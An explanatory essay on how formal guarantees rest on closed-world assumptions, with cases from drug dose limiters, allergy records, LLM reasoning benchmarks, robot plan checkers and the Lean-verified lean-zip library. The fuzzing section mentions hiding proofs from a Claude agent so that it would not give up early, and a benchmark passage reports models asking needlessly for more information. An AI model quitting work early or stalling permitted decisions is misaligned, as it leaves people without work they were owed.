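# Closed-world assumptions and the limits of proven guarantees in real environments

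## Guarantees, assumptions and closed worlds

A formal guarantee is a mathematically proven property of a system, for example that a program never reads memory it does not own, or that a pump never delivers more than a set amount of drug. Engineers prove such properties of software, chips, communication protocols and control systems, usually using programs that search for or check proofs. Every such proof rests on assumptions about the system's environment, meaning everything outside the system that affects it, such as users, patients, networks and the underlying hardware. If an assumption is false when the system is in use, the proof is still correct, but it no longer guarantees the property for that system.

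The closed-world assumption comes from database theory. Under it, a statement counts as false if it is neither in the record nor implied by it. This is a sensible way to read an airline timetable, but it is risky for a list of the things that can go wrong around a machine, because people come to treat unlisted failures as impossible and nobody checks for the moment when the guarantee stops applying. The problem is an old one in software engineering, and it has gained a wider audience because some researchers propose using proofs to make advanced AI safe.

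### What a proof establishes

A hypothetical dose limiter sits between a nurse's keypad and a drug pump. Before each dose, its program reads the time, adds up every dose in its record from the past sixty minutes, and blocks the new one if the total would exceed 10 units. The manufacturer wants to know that no patient can ever get more than 10 units in an hour. A short argument can settle this, but testing cannot, because there are infinitely many possible sequences of requests and a tester can try only some of them.

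In any hour with at least one dose, all the earlier doses fell within the sixty minutes before the last one, so the program counted them when it allowed the last. The program allows a dose only if the total comes to 10 units or less, so no hour can contain more than 10 units.

The proof covers every sequence of requests at once, including the ones nobody has thought of. It reasons about mathematical stand-ins, in which a dose has a time and an amount, a record holds the doses, and time is a number that grows. It needs stand-ins because logic operates on statements and a pump is a physical object, so somebody has to write statements that describe the pump, and the proof assumes they are true. That is why the result always has the form "if the assumptions hold, the property holds". An engineer can prove an assumption from others, for example by using facts about the memory chip to prove that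 the record keeps every dose, but then the facts about the chip are the assumptions.

### The model and the device

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects the assumptions behind proofs in 104 papers about cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars and medical pumps in which software controls something physical. Its definitions use four ingredients: the real system w, the environment e in which it runs, the model m that the proof is about, and the artefacts x that engineers used in designing or verifying it, such as training data or calibration logs.

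An *abstract guarantee*, Ĝ, is a yes-or-no property of the model and its artefacts. Someone can establish it at a desk before any device exists. An *operational guarantee*, G, is a falsifiable statement about the real system in its environment: this pump, on this ward, never delivers more than 10 units in an hour. An *assumption*, A, is a statement about all four ingredients taken together, and it carries the abstract guarantee over to the operational one:

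(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here u stands for the combination of w, e, m and x, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The formula means that if the model has the property, and the assumption holds for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system has the property. Li and colleagues call the assumption a "bridge". Their example of a bridge that involves all four of w, e, m and x is "no distribution shift", the assumption that what a system observes in operation follows the same statistical pattern as the data used to train and calibrate its model. If a monitor's error rate was proved under that assumption, the monitor may have any error rate once the pattern changes.

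They also require that an assumption can be either true or false. They therefore excluded statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" from their survey, because nothing definite would count as a violation.

The implication in the formula runs only one way, so when A fails, G may be either true or false. A limiter with a faulty clock might deliver safe doses for years because no nurse happens to ask for a second dose at the wrong moment. The proof no longer gives a reason for confidence in the pump, but harm may or may not follow. The loss is hard to notice from the ward because, as long as the doses stay safe, the pump looks the same as one whose guarantee still holds.

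### Specifications and requirements

Software engineers had already run into the same difficulty from another direction. Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separated two things that people tend to run together. A *requirement* is a condition that the customer wants to be true in the world. A *specification* is a condition on the interface between the machine and the world, and it gives a programmer enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. What links them is a description of how the environment behaves. Writing R for the requirement, S for the specification and E for that description, Jackson states the relation as

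E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from E and S by logic alone, with no further knowledge of the environment.

Jackson's example of a lift shows how much depends on E. The requirement is that the car rise to a floor and stop there. The machine can switch the motor, but it has no direct access to the car's position. It gets a signal from a sensor that is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and a quarter of an inch above it. A rising car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops, so a program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If wear lets the car coast 12 inches, it stops 3.75 inches too high and passengers can trip over the step, even though the program has met its specification.

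Jackson developed these ideas with Pamela Zave, who writes of their joint work that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing". In *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page that condenses their 1997 paper on the subject, E describes the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine", so programming cannot make E true.

E can also contain assumptions that are plausible but false. In *From Worlds to Machines*, the requirements engineer Axel van Lamsweerde gives the example of an automatic handbrake that should release when, and only when, the driver wants to set off. The controller cannot detect what the driver wants, so the designer assumes that she wants to set off if and only if she presses the accelerator, that she presses it if and only if the engine speed rises, and that the engine speed rises if and only if a reading available to the controller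 changes. But on a hot day the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, and the brake releases when the driver wants to stay put. The specification followed logically from the assumptions, but one of them was false. Van Lamsweerde also cites a more serious case, the landing of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw on a rainy day, which may have gone wrong because the braking logic relied on the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. An aircraft can move along a wet runway without its wheels turning.

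Jackson gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when an indicator on the control panel showed that a valve was shut while it was open. The indicator responded to the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, and its designers had treated the current and the valve's position as the same thing.

The two vocabularies are compatible, but they classify failures slightly differently. If a memory fault wipes a dose from the limiter's record, the real machine no longer matches the model and fails its own specification. If somebody connects a second pump to the same patient, the limiter still meets its specification, but the requirement fails. In Li and colleagues' formula, both are failures of A. Jackson's terms also show who has to act. The machine's builders are responsible for the memory fault, but they can't fix the second pump problem by making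 the machine meet its specification more reliably.

### Closed, open and local closed worlds

A timetable lists the flights that exist, and travellers assume that any flight missing from it does not run. Reiter (1977) turned this assumption into a definition in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a report that appeared in book form the following year.

Let D be a database, meaning a collection of facts and rules. An atomic statement applies one relation to named things, as in "Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse". The *closed-world assumption* adds to D the negation of every atomic statement that nobody can derive from D:

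D* = D ∪ {¬A : A is an atomic statement and D ⊬ A}

The symbol ⊬ means "does not prove". One then answers questions from the enlarged database D*. Under the *open-world assumption*, one answers from D alone, and anything D neither proves nor refutes stays unknown.

Reiter's illustration has four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). The database records that a teaches A and B, that b teaches B, and that c teaches C. Asked who does not teach B, most people would answer c and d. Under the open-world assumption the answer is nobody, because no entry states that c or d does not teach B. To get the expected answer in an open world, someone would have to enter eight negative facts alongside the four positive ones. Larger databases need proportionally more negative facts. In a timetable of 500 flights among 100 cities, 500 statements of the form "this flight goes from this city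 to that city" are true, and nearly five million are false.

The closed-world assumption saves an enormous amount of writing, but Reiter is clear that it requires "no gaps in our knowledge". Whoever uses it presumes that the database is complete for every relation in it. Reiter thought this presumption was warranted in most applications. It surely is for a timetable, since the airline decides which flights exist and the record more or less determines the facts. Few things in a system's environment are determined by a record in this way.

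The rule can also make a consistent database inconsistent. Suppose a database contains only the statement "a has property P or b has property P". Neither half is derivable, so the rule adds the denial of each, and the enlarged database contradicts itself. For example, if a ward's records show that one of two nurses gave a dose, but not which, staff applying the rule would conclude that neither did. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn database. In such a database, each statement has at most one positive part, as in "if these conditions hold, then this follows". Many ordinary databases are of this kind. But if an entry is missing from a Horn database, some of its answers will be wrong, even though they are consistent with each other.

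Most real records are complete in some respects and patchy in others. A hospital ward may record every drug its nurses give but have little information about what a patient took at home. A *local closed-world assumption* applies the closed-world rule only to the kinds of fact that someone has declared complete, and treats other missing facts as unknown. If the ward's record for a patient contains no penicillin, we can conclude that no nurse there has given the patient penicillin, but not whether the patient has ever taken it. The declaration of completeness is a further assumption, and it is false if, for example, a temporary nurse records doses only on paper.

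Programming languages such as Prolog use a version of the closed-world assumption called *negation as failure*. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, gives the rule that a program may infer not-P if every possible proof of P fails. Unlike Reiter's definition, which depends only on which statements have proofs, this rule requires the program to finish searching for a proof before it can conclude anything. Clark showed that every negative conclusion the rule yields also follows from a "completed" version of the database. Completion, roughly, turns a list of sufficient conditions into a definition. For example, "the pump stops if the battery is flat, and it stops if the line is blocked" becomes "the pump stops if and only if the battery is flat or the line is blocked". A programmer who writes down two causes therefore rules out a third, perhaps without meaning to. The textbook section *Complete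 Knowledge Assumption* adds that, without some such assumption of completeness, a knowledge base made of facts and simple if-then rules never entails the negation of an atomic statement.

### How one new fact overturns a conclusion

In ordinary logic, a proved conclusion stays proved when premises are added. Closed-world reasoning lacks this property, so logicians call it *non-monotonic*. *Know your exceptions* (Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, 2024) gives a small example. A knowledge base holds three statements: Tweety flies, Tweety is a bird, and Chilly is a bird. It does not contain "Chilly flies", so under the closed-world assumption Chilly does not fly. If someone then adds "Chilly flies", the earlier conclusion must be withdrawn, even though nothing about Chilly has changed.

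Closed-world systems do not mark default conclusions to distinguish them from things somebody has checked, though such a mark would help. Reiter proved that deleting every purely negative statement from a consistent Horn database does not change the answer to any closed-world query. On a ward, the system would therefore answer no when asked whether a patient has had a dose today, with or without an entry such as "I checked, and this patient has had no dose today."

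A guarantee combines the two kinds of reasoning. The theorem "if the assumptions hold, the property holds" is ordinary logic, and no new fact about the world can overturn it. The claim that the assumptions hold here and now is usually a default, which engineers accept because nobody has reported a violation. That claim is as easy to overturn as the one about Chilly, and the theorem's practical value depends entirely on it.

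### Closing the list of what can happen

Strictly speaking, the closed-world assumption treats a list of facts as complete, such as which flights run or who teaches whom. The idea also applies more widely, to the list of things the environment can do. For example, an engineer might model a network that can lose messages but never delivers one twice. A proof about that model covers only networks without duplicates, even if nobody decided that duplicates were impossible.

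This use of the term is much broader than the one in Reiter's paper. There, a statement counts as false if a search of the database fails to prove it. The proof about the network model has no such step. Instead, someone excludes possibilities earlier, when choosing what to put in the model. The errors are still similar, because in both cases people treat what the description omits as false or impossible. The error in the model is more dangerous, because people can look for a missing fact of a familiar kind, but they would not know to look for a possibility that nobody had imagined.

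John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called the underlying difficulty the *qualification problem*. Nobody can list all the conditions on which even an ordinary action depends. Crossing a river by rowboat requires oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other, and someone can always add another condition to the list. McCarthy was equally interested in how people manage despite this. In an old puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. People solving it normally assume that there is no bridge nearby, because the puzzle doesn't mention one.

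McCarthy reproduced this in logic with *circumscription*. As Sacco and colleagues describe it, each general rule includes an exception ("a bird flies unless it is abnormal"), and the reasoner assumes as little abnormality as the known facts allow. This works well for puzzles, because their authors can be trusted to mention whatever matters, but no one can be relied on to do that for a hospital ward or a runway.

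Listing more assumptions helps, up to a point. Sacco and colleagues borrow a dilemma from the philosophy of science that applies here almost unchanged. Turning a rule with exceptions into a strict law by naming every exception will probably produce a false law, because one forgotten case is enough to refute it. Adding "provided that nothing interferes" instead makes the statement safe only by making it nearly empty. The assumption that the environment behaves reasonably is nearly empty in the same way, which is why Li and colleagues would not count it. Jackson reaches a similar view from engineering practice, writing that a general statement about the environment may have "an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases". Probably the best anyone can do is to list definite assumptions, each of which can fail in a recognisable way, and accept that the list is incomplete.

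### The dose limiter and the clock

The limiter's proof has such an unlisted condition. Under its specification, whenever the program allows a dose, that dose and any others stamped within the sixty minutes up to the current clock reading must total no more than 10 units. The requirement is that the patient get no more than 10 units in any real hour. On the night summer time ends, the clock goes back from 2:00 to 1:00.

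| Real time since the first dose | Clock reading | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 1:55 | The record is empty for the past hour. The limiter allows 10 units and stamps them 1:55. |
| 5 minutes | 2:00, then 1:00 | The clock goes back one hour. |
| 10 minutes | 1:05 | A nurse requests 10 units. The program looks for doses stamped between 12:05 and 1:05, finds none, and allows the request. |

The patient has received 20 units in ten minutes. The program did not count the earlier dose because, according to the clock, that dose was still fifty minutes in the future.

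The program has no bug and met its specification at both 1:55 and 1:05, and the proof is valid. Its crucial step was that all the earlier doses of an hour fall within the sixty minutes before the last one. This is trivial in the model, where time is a number that only grows. On the ward it is true only while the clock moves forward in step with real time. Nobody had to write that condition down, because time in the model could not behave any other way. The abstract guarantee therefore still holds, but the operational guarantee does not. Anyone who reads the time stamps the next morning will also be misled, because the limiter will appear to have allowed 10 units at 1:05 and another 10 at 1:55, which its rule forbids.

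The record was also complete, with the 1:55 dose entered correctly. The program did use negation as failure, since it found no dose in the past hour and concluded that none had been given, but that inference is safe when the record is complete and the clock is sound. The error came from overlooking something that clocks can do. If the clock had worked properly but a nurse had given the first 10 units by syringe without recording them, the patient would again have received 20 units in ten minutes, this time because a fact was missing from a list treated as closed. Better record-keeping would have prevented that accident but not the one caused by the clock.

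A designer who knew about the clock change would have used a timer that counts elapsed minutes and ignores the time of day. That would remove the failure, but the proof would then depend on a new assumption, that the timer keeps counting while someone changes the battery.

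## When a missing record is read as "no"

The dose limiter gave a double dose although its record was complete. Records with gaps are far more common, and software often fills the gaps with "no". Suppose a hospital's prescribing program has one rule about penicillin: allow it if the patient's record lists no penicillin allergy. An order then goes through like this:

1. A doctor orders penicillin for a patient.
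2. The program searches the patient's allergy list for penicillin.
3. The search works normally and returns nothing.
4. The program treats the empty result as the fact "this patient is not allergic to penicillin".
5. The condition of the rule holds, so the program allows the order and a nurse gives the drug.

Step 4 is the closed-world assumption. It's easy to miss because in the code it is usually a test of whether a list is empty. The doctor sees an order go through and can't tell whether anybody asked the patient about allergies.

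An engineer could prove that this program never allows penicillin for a patient whose penicillin allergy is on the list. But the hospital requires that no allergic patient get penicillin, and the proof supports that only if every allergic patient has an entry.

The harm this inference can do depends on which fact is missing. If a rule allows a drug only when a consultant has approved it, a missing approval blocks the order, and the worst result is usually a delay. In the penicillin rule, the missing fact is a hazard, so reading its absence as "no" removes the only thing that would have blocked the order.

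### What an empty list can mean

A program can find the same empty allergy list for three patients for different reasons. The first patient told a nurse that she has no allergies. Nobody asked the second. The third is allergic to penicillin, but the record is in another clinic's system, which was down when the program searched. The program has good grounds for a "no" only for the first patient.

FHIR, the standards organisation HL7's standard for exchanging health records, keeps these cases apart. HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance* distinguishes between a patient with no known allergies, a document that leaves allergies out, and a patient whose allergies nobody has reviewed. A sender can also attach one of six standard reasons to an empty list. Health NZ's *FHIR New Zealand Patient Summary IG* (2024), a draft guide for the country's health service, adds a seventh for a source that cannot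 be reached.

| Reason for the empty list | Meaning | What a prescribing program can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Nil known | Someone made reasonable enquiries and found nothing to list | No known allergy |
| Not asked | Nobody has made enquiries | Unknown; ask the patient |
| Not started | Nobody has begun to fill in the list | Unknown; ask the patient |
| Unavailable | Nobody can get the information, for example because the patient is unconscious | Unknown, and asking will not help |
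| Withheld | The sender left the content out for privacy or confidentiality | Unknown, although somebody may know |
| Closed | The list is no longer relevant or useful | Unknown; look for a current list |
| Source system unavailable (New Zealand) | The system that holds the data is not responding | Unknown; try again later |

Only "nil known" supports the inference in step 4. It is defined as a clinical user's positive statement and "not a default position asserted by a computer system". Without that restriction, software could enter "nil known" whenever it found nothing, and the code would carry no more information than a blank. Even when a clinical user enters it, "nil known" is weaker than "no", because a patient who has never taken penicillin may be allergic to it without knowing.

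These distinctions are easily lost before they reach the program that needs them. HL7 prefers to store "no known allergy" as its own entry, so that a search for allergies will find it. "Not asked" goes into a separate list object, which the same search doesn't return. In *Searching for a negated result*, a thread on a forum for FHIR developers, Nizamov (2021) complained that nothing in the search settings indicates that a program should fetch that list as well. The post also gives "not asked" as the recommended code for "no known allergy", a confusion that separate codes should prevent.

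In two hospital record systems, an empty response to an allergy query means that nobody has asked the patient about allergies, according to Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints* and Cerner's *allergy intolerance*. A programmer who hasn't read those pages could easily take it to mean that the patient has none. Nothing about the response suggests a problem. Suresh (2021), in *Absence of Patient Record*, asked the FHIR forum whether a server with no allergy information about a patient should return an error, and another developer replied that it should send an empty result with the usual success code.

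### How often allergy lists have gaps

*Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* (Bakor and Ramírez, 2026) compared a Madrid hospital's records with those of local primary care for 223 patients with a documented drug allergy. The hospital's allergy section had no entry for 18.4% of them, and the primary care system had none for 44.4%. Only 88 patients had entries in both, and for 12 of those the two systems listed entirely different drugs. Another five patients had their allergy recorded only in free-text notes, which a program searching the allergy list would miss.

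One patient went into anaphylactic shock, a life-threatening allergic reaction, after staff gave them amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The allergy was missing from the electronic record, so the software raised no alert.

These percentages measure how often a documented allergy is missing from a system. An empty list is wrong much less often. *Documentation of Drug and Non‐Drug Allergies in Public Hospital Electronic Health Records* (Lee, Harnik and Gore, 2025) puts the share of people who report a drug allergy at 5% to 10%. Take 1,000 patients of whom 100 report one, and suppose that 44 of the 100 have no entry, as in Madrid's primary care system. Then 944 patients have empty lists, and 44 of those lists, or just under 5%, are wrong. The real danger is smaller still, because over 90% of reported drug allergies prove inaccurate when doctors formally assess them. This is only a rough illustration,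 but it suggests that people come to trust empty lists because nearly all of them are right and the wrong ones look no different.

Some gaps come from software design. Lee and colleagues' survey of British allergy specialists indicated that only 55% of record systems accept both a food allergy and "no known drug allergy" for the same patient. In the other systems, a clinician whose patient is allergic to peanuts but has no drug allergies can record only one of these facts. If the clinician leaves out the statement about drug allergies, the record looks as though nobody asked about them. Lee and colleagues also cite an American analysis of 744 allergy-related incidents, in which incomplete or inaccurate documentation contributed to about half of the incidents and data exchange failures to 12%.

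Paper records have the same problem. The audit *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* found an allergy status on 94.3% of patients' drug charts but in only 25.0% of their clinical notes, so a doctor can infer almost nothing about a patient's allergies from a blank in those notes.

### When closure is justified, and when it contradicts itself

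Reading a missing record as "no" is correct if the source is complete for the kind of fact in question. A hospital's register of doctors who may prescribe chemotherapy is complete because a doctor may prescribe it only if her name is on the register. Patients have allergies whether or not they are listed, so an allergy list is complete only if people have asked every patient and entered every answer.

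Some records can't be complete, even if someone declares them so. Suppose a patient had a severe reaction after taking amoxicillin and ibuprofen together, and the doctor records only that one of the two caused it. As with the dose that one of two nurses gave, under closure both possibilities count as false because neither is recorded, which contradicts the record that one of them is true.

A prescribing program wouldn't detect the contradiction, because it checks one drug at a time. It would allow amoxicillin on Monday and ibuprofen on Tuesday, each time because the record doesn't establish an allergy to that drug. A complete record would show which drug was responsible, so an entry like "one of these two" proves the record is incomplete.

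HL7's practical solution is to enter each suspected substance separately and mark it "unconfirmed". The record then lists both amoxicillin and ibuprofen as suspects, so a program can block both drugs. If tests later clear one of them, a clinician changes its status to "refuted". This method loses some information, because once ibuprofen is cleared, the original entry would imply that amoxicillin was to blame, but the two separate entries don't.

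### Completeness statements

The general remedy is to record what the record covers. A *completeness statement* declares that a source contains every true fact of a certain kind. For a relation P and a record D, it has this form:

for every e, if P(e) is true, then D ⊢ P(e)

If D does not prove P(e), it follows that P(e) is false. The step from "no entry" to "no" is now an ordinary deduction from an explicit premise that someone can check, date or withdraw.

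Completeness statements also show which answers to a combined question are reliable. Suppose a hospital's admissions list is complete but its allergy list is not, and a nurse asks for all the patients on ward 5 with a penicillin allergy. The answer may leave out allergic patients on the ward. But it can safely exclude anyone who isn't on the admissions list, since that person isn't on ward 5.

A completeness statement has to be narrow enough to be true. HL7's *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide* has separate codes for having no information about a patient's allergies, for "no known allergies", and for "no known medication allergies". When a nurse asks a patient and records "no known medication allergies" with that day's date, the entry is in effect a completeness statement about one patient and one kind of allergy.

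A written completeness statement can also go out of date. Unlike a closed-world conclusion, which the program works out afresh each time, it stays until someone deletes it. HL7 gives the example of a list that contains "no known food allergies" and then gains an intolerance to grape flavour. Someone has to remove the older entry, or the list will contradict itself.

With completeness statements, the hospital could replace its penicillin rule. The program would block the drug if the list contained a confirmed or suspected penicillin allergy. It would allow the drug if the list contained neither and a current statement said the list was complete for drug allergies. Otherwise, it would tell the doctor to ask about allergies. This is a local closed-world rule, and a proof about it would depend on the completeness statements being true. They won't always be true, because a clinician in a hurry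 can tick "no known allergies" to get past a screen.

### Whether language models follow the rule

Language models increasingly work as agents that look up records and act on them, so they too have to decide what a missing fact means. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether models can do this when the prompt states the rule to apply and lists the kinds of fact that are complete. It used templates to generate 320 small scenarios in eight settings, including hospital access, finance and robot operations. Each scenario appears under an open-world rule, a closed-world rule and a local closed-world rule, which makes 960 questions.

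In one scenario, a service may go live if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. Service F has passed its tests, but the record contains nothing about approval. The claim that Service F may go live is therefore "unknown" under the open-world rule and "false" under the closed-world rule. It is also "false" under the local rule, because the prompt lists permission to go live among the kinds of fact for which the record is complete.

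The rule affects the correct answer in 192 of the scenarios. In the other 128, the record either proves the answer or explicitly contradicts it, so a model can answer correctly without applying the rule. A program that always treated missing facts the same way would get 70% of all the questions right. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the 192 scenarios each model got right under all three rules. Such a program would score zero on this measure. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs.

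| Model | All questions correct | Rule-dependent scenarios correct under all three rules | Local rule, complete kind of fact: correctly answered "false" | Local rule, incomplete kind of fact: correctly answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 52.4 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 100 |
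| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100 |

Under the local rule, the two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium never answered "no" because a record was missing from an incomplete source, but they often answered "unknown" when the prompt had declared the source complete. In a second test, the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. These three asked for more information in 21% to 23% of the cases where the missing fact already justified a denial, and Llama 4 Scout did so in 46%.

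That failure is mild and wastes somebody's time. But the second test couldn't have exposed the penicillin error, because a "false" in that test always led to a refusal and never to an action.

The more dangerous mistake did appear when Belardinelli and colleagues split the evidence between a complete source and an incomplete one. In the basic test, DeepSeek V4 Flash had treated incomplete kinds of fact correctly every time. With two sources, it read absence from the incomplete one as "no" in 30% of the relevant cases. Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout mostly made the opposite mistake, failing to read absence from the complete source as "no" in over 70% of cases. A model's success with the rule in one format seems to be only weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

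The last test changed the rule during a conversation. At first no kind of fact was treated as complete, then every kind was, and then only those on a short list. All the models handled the change from open to closed almost perfectly. Errors came with the change to the short list, when it still covered the fact in question and the answer should have stayed "false". Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97% of these cases, Mistral Small in 79% and Mistral Medium in 33%.

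Belardinelli and colleagues tested no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score shows that the questions are clear and that a model can answer them. Maverick came out in 2025, before the DeepSeek V4 models, so newer models aren't automatically better at this. The scenarios are short and formulaic, and the models used no real tools. Most importantly, the prompt always stated which facts were complete. An agent in a hospital or company would usually have to find that out itself, which is probably harder.

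### Open-world checking of robot plans

A household robot plans from a record built from its cameras, which can miss things. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, argue that this makes closed-world planning unsafe. If no sensor has detected flammable liquid in a container, a closed-world program concludes that there is none. The assumption can also make a robot too cautious. If the record contains nothing about whether the stove works, a closed-world program concludes that it doesn't and rejects any plan to cook, whereas an open-world program can ask the user.

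In their system, a language model writes a plan and a logic program checks each step against a set of safety rules and a description of the room. If the program finds a step unsafe, it sends back an explanation, for example that the microwave is on and the pot is metal, and the model revises the plan. If the program lacks a fact it needs, it prompts the user for it, adds the answer to the description and checks again.

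Wu and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks. The system completed 77.3% of the tasks, and none of its plans led to a hazardous action. A language model planning without any checks completed 56.8%, and 11.9% of its plans included hazardous actions. But the checked system wrongly rejected more of the safe tasks, 20.2% compared with 16.5% for the unchecked model.

These results can't all be attributed to open-world reasoning. A language model that simply had the safety rules in its prompt reduced hazardous actions to 0.9% and wrongly rejected 21.4% of safe tasks, so much of the gain, and of the excess caution, seems to come from the rules themselves. The study also didn't compare the system with a closed-world checker that had the same rules. The main test used room descriptions that people had verified by hand, which removed most of the gaps that open-world reasoning is supposed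 to handle. The system's own image-processing stage, tested separately, was 76.3% accurate on average.

Wu and colleagues ran a separate test with faulty descriptions, such as an object listed as both plastic and metal, or a liquid of unknown type. The system stopped to ask every time, but each of those descriptions contained an entry that could prompt a question. If the cameras miss a bottle of bleach altogether, the description has no entry for it, so nothing prompts the program to ask. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the checker cannot detect the hazard when an object is missed in this way.

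The list of hazards has a similar gap. The checker searches for a proof that a step leads to an unsafe state, and it appears to approve any plan for which it finds no such proof and identifies no missing fact that it needs. That amounts to a closed-world assumption about hazards, in a system built to avoid such assumptions. Wu and colleagues give the example of a cat in a microwave, which the program would not flag as dangerous without a rule that covers it. They respond by writing general rules, such as one against heating any living thing, and drawing them from a wide range of safety documents. This makes omissions rarer, but nobody can show that the list is complete.

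Removing that last closed-world step would mean requiring proof that each action is harmless. Before switching on a stove, the robot would have to establish that there is no gas leak, no towel on the burner, no child within reach, and so on through a list that, as McCarthy's qualification problem implies, has no end. A system that treated everything unrecorded as unknown, and refused to act on anything unknown, would never switch on the stove. In medicine, treating patients as allergic whenever their allergy status is unknown would needlessly deny many of them the best antibiotic.

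Asking the user helps only as long as the user considers each question. The hospital software in Madrid responds to a recorded allergy with a warning and the question "Do you want to continue?", and Bakor and Ramírez note that doctors override a high proportion of such alerts. If a robot asked about every gap in its knowledge, users would soon ignore its questions too. It makes more sense to ask only when a wrong guess could do serious harm and the user probably knows the answer. For every other gap the designer has to choose a default, and any safety guarantee for the robot depends on those defaults being right.

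## What proofs about programs and neural networks leave out

The robot's plan checker is a program. A compiler translated it and a processor runs it, and a proof about the checker would normally assume that both work correctly. Engineers call this layer the *trusted computing base*, meaning the software and hardware that a proof relies on but does not cover.

The term "trusted computing base" comes from the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), the component that enforces the security rules had to resist tampering, be impossible to bypass, and be small enough to check completely. A component belongs to the trusted base if its failure could break the guarantee, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust it.

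*Granite* (2026), which presents a method for verifying processors, gives a typical list of what a proof leaves in the trusted base. The proof covers the processor's circuit design, but it still relies on about 700 lines defining what each instruction should do and may leak, a definition of what an attacker can observe, models of the memory and the outside world, the program that checks the proof, and a program that prints the circuit in a standard hardware language. Most of these items are descriptions, and if one is wrong, the proof does not establish the guarantee for the real processor.

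*SoK* (2026), a review of verification tools for cryptographic proof systems, points out that the theorem itself must also be trusted, since a proof checker will accept a valid proof of a badly worded theorem. CopilotVerifier, a tool that verifies C programs, relies on the Clang compiler, and *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) notes that a program's meaning could change if the user compiles it with different settings.

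A verified program can therefore still fail in four places:

- a part of the program that nobody verified
- the specification, if it omits something that people need
- the hardware, or the runtime, which is the support code that every program in a given language uses
- the proof checker, if it accepts an invalid proof

The second kind of failure can happen in very simple programs. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) describes proofs of "leftpad", a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. The proofs treat width as the number of characters, but users care about the width on the screen. A Hebrew letter with several marks takes up one space but counts as several characters, so the verified program adds too little padding. Proving that the width on the screen is correct would require reasoning about the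 Unicode standard, whose core document is 1,243 pages long.

### The lean-zip theorem

zlib is a C library for compressing data, and a great many programs include it. In early 2026 an AI agent rewrote it in Lean, a language in which people write both programs and proofs, in an experiment that Kim Morrison ran at the organisation that develops Lean. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a Lean proof. As Lean's chief architect recounts, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, the agent was Claude, with no special training in theorem proving. It wrote a readable version of the library, got it through zlib's existing tests, and proved theorems about it with little human guidance. The result is lean-zip, and its main theorem amounts to this:

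for every byte string d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes and every compression level k, decompress(compress(d, k)) = d

The size limit of 2³⁰ bytes is one gibibyte (GiB), or about 1.07 billion bytes. De Moura explains that the AI chose it because it needed some bound to complete the proof and this one worked, not because compression requires it. Slides that Lean (2026) published in June give a newer version of the theorem, which holds for data of any size up to an output limit that the caller sets.

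This is nearly all that people who compress their own files could want. Every file under the limit comes back intact at every compression level, including files unlike any a tester would try.

But the theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced. If a stranger sends any other file, the decompressor could report an error or return rubbish without violating the theorem. The theorem also sets no limit on time or memory, so a decompressor that needed a terabyte of memory for every file would satisfy it. So would a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged, although the zlib tests rule that out.

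Many people use compression software to open files they did not make, and they need it to open hostile files safely. Such a file often arrives as a ZIP archive, which wraps the compressed data in headers that give names and sizes. A separate module of lean-zip reads those headers, and nobody had proved any theorem about it.

The *lean-zip* README, by kim-em, lists two further gaps. When a program decompresses data piece by piece, nothing limits the total output, so a small hostile file could expand until it fills the memory or disk. When lean-zip extracts an archive, it first creates the directories and then writes the files. Between those steps, another user of the same computer could replace a directory with a link to somewhere else. The round-trip theorem is about byte strings and does not model other users.

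### What 106 million test runs found

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of how far lean-zip's guarantee reached. In April 2026, the programmer kirancodes had a Claude agent spend a weekend *fuzzing* the code, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. kirancodes also removed the C version of zlib, which lean-zip offers as an alternative.

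The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, covering compression, decompression and the extraction of several archive formats. It used tools that detect memory errors, and it wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on past vulnerabilities in zlib. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory error in lean-zip's own code. Four inputs caused crashes, which exposed two bugs.

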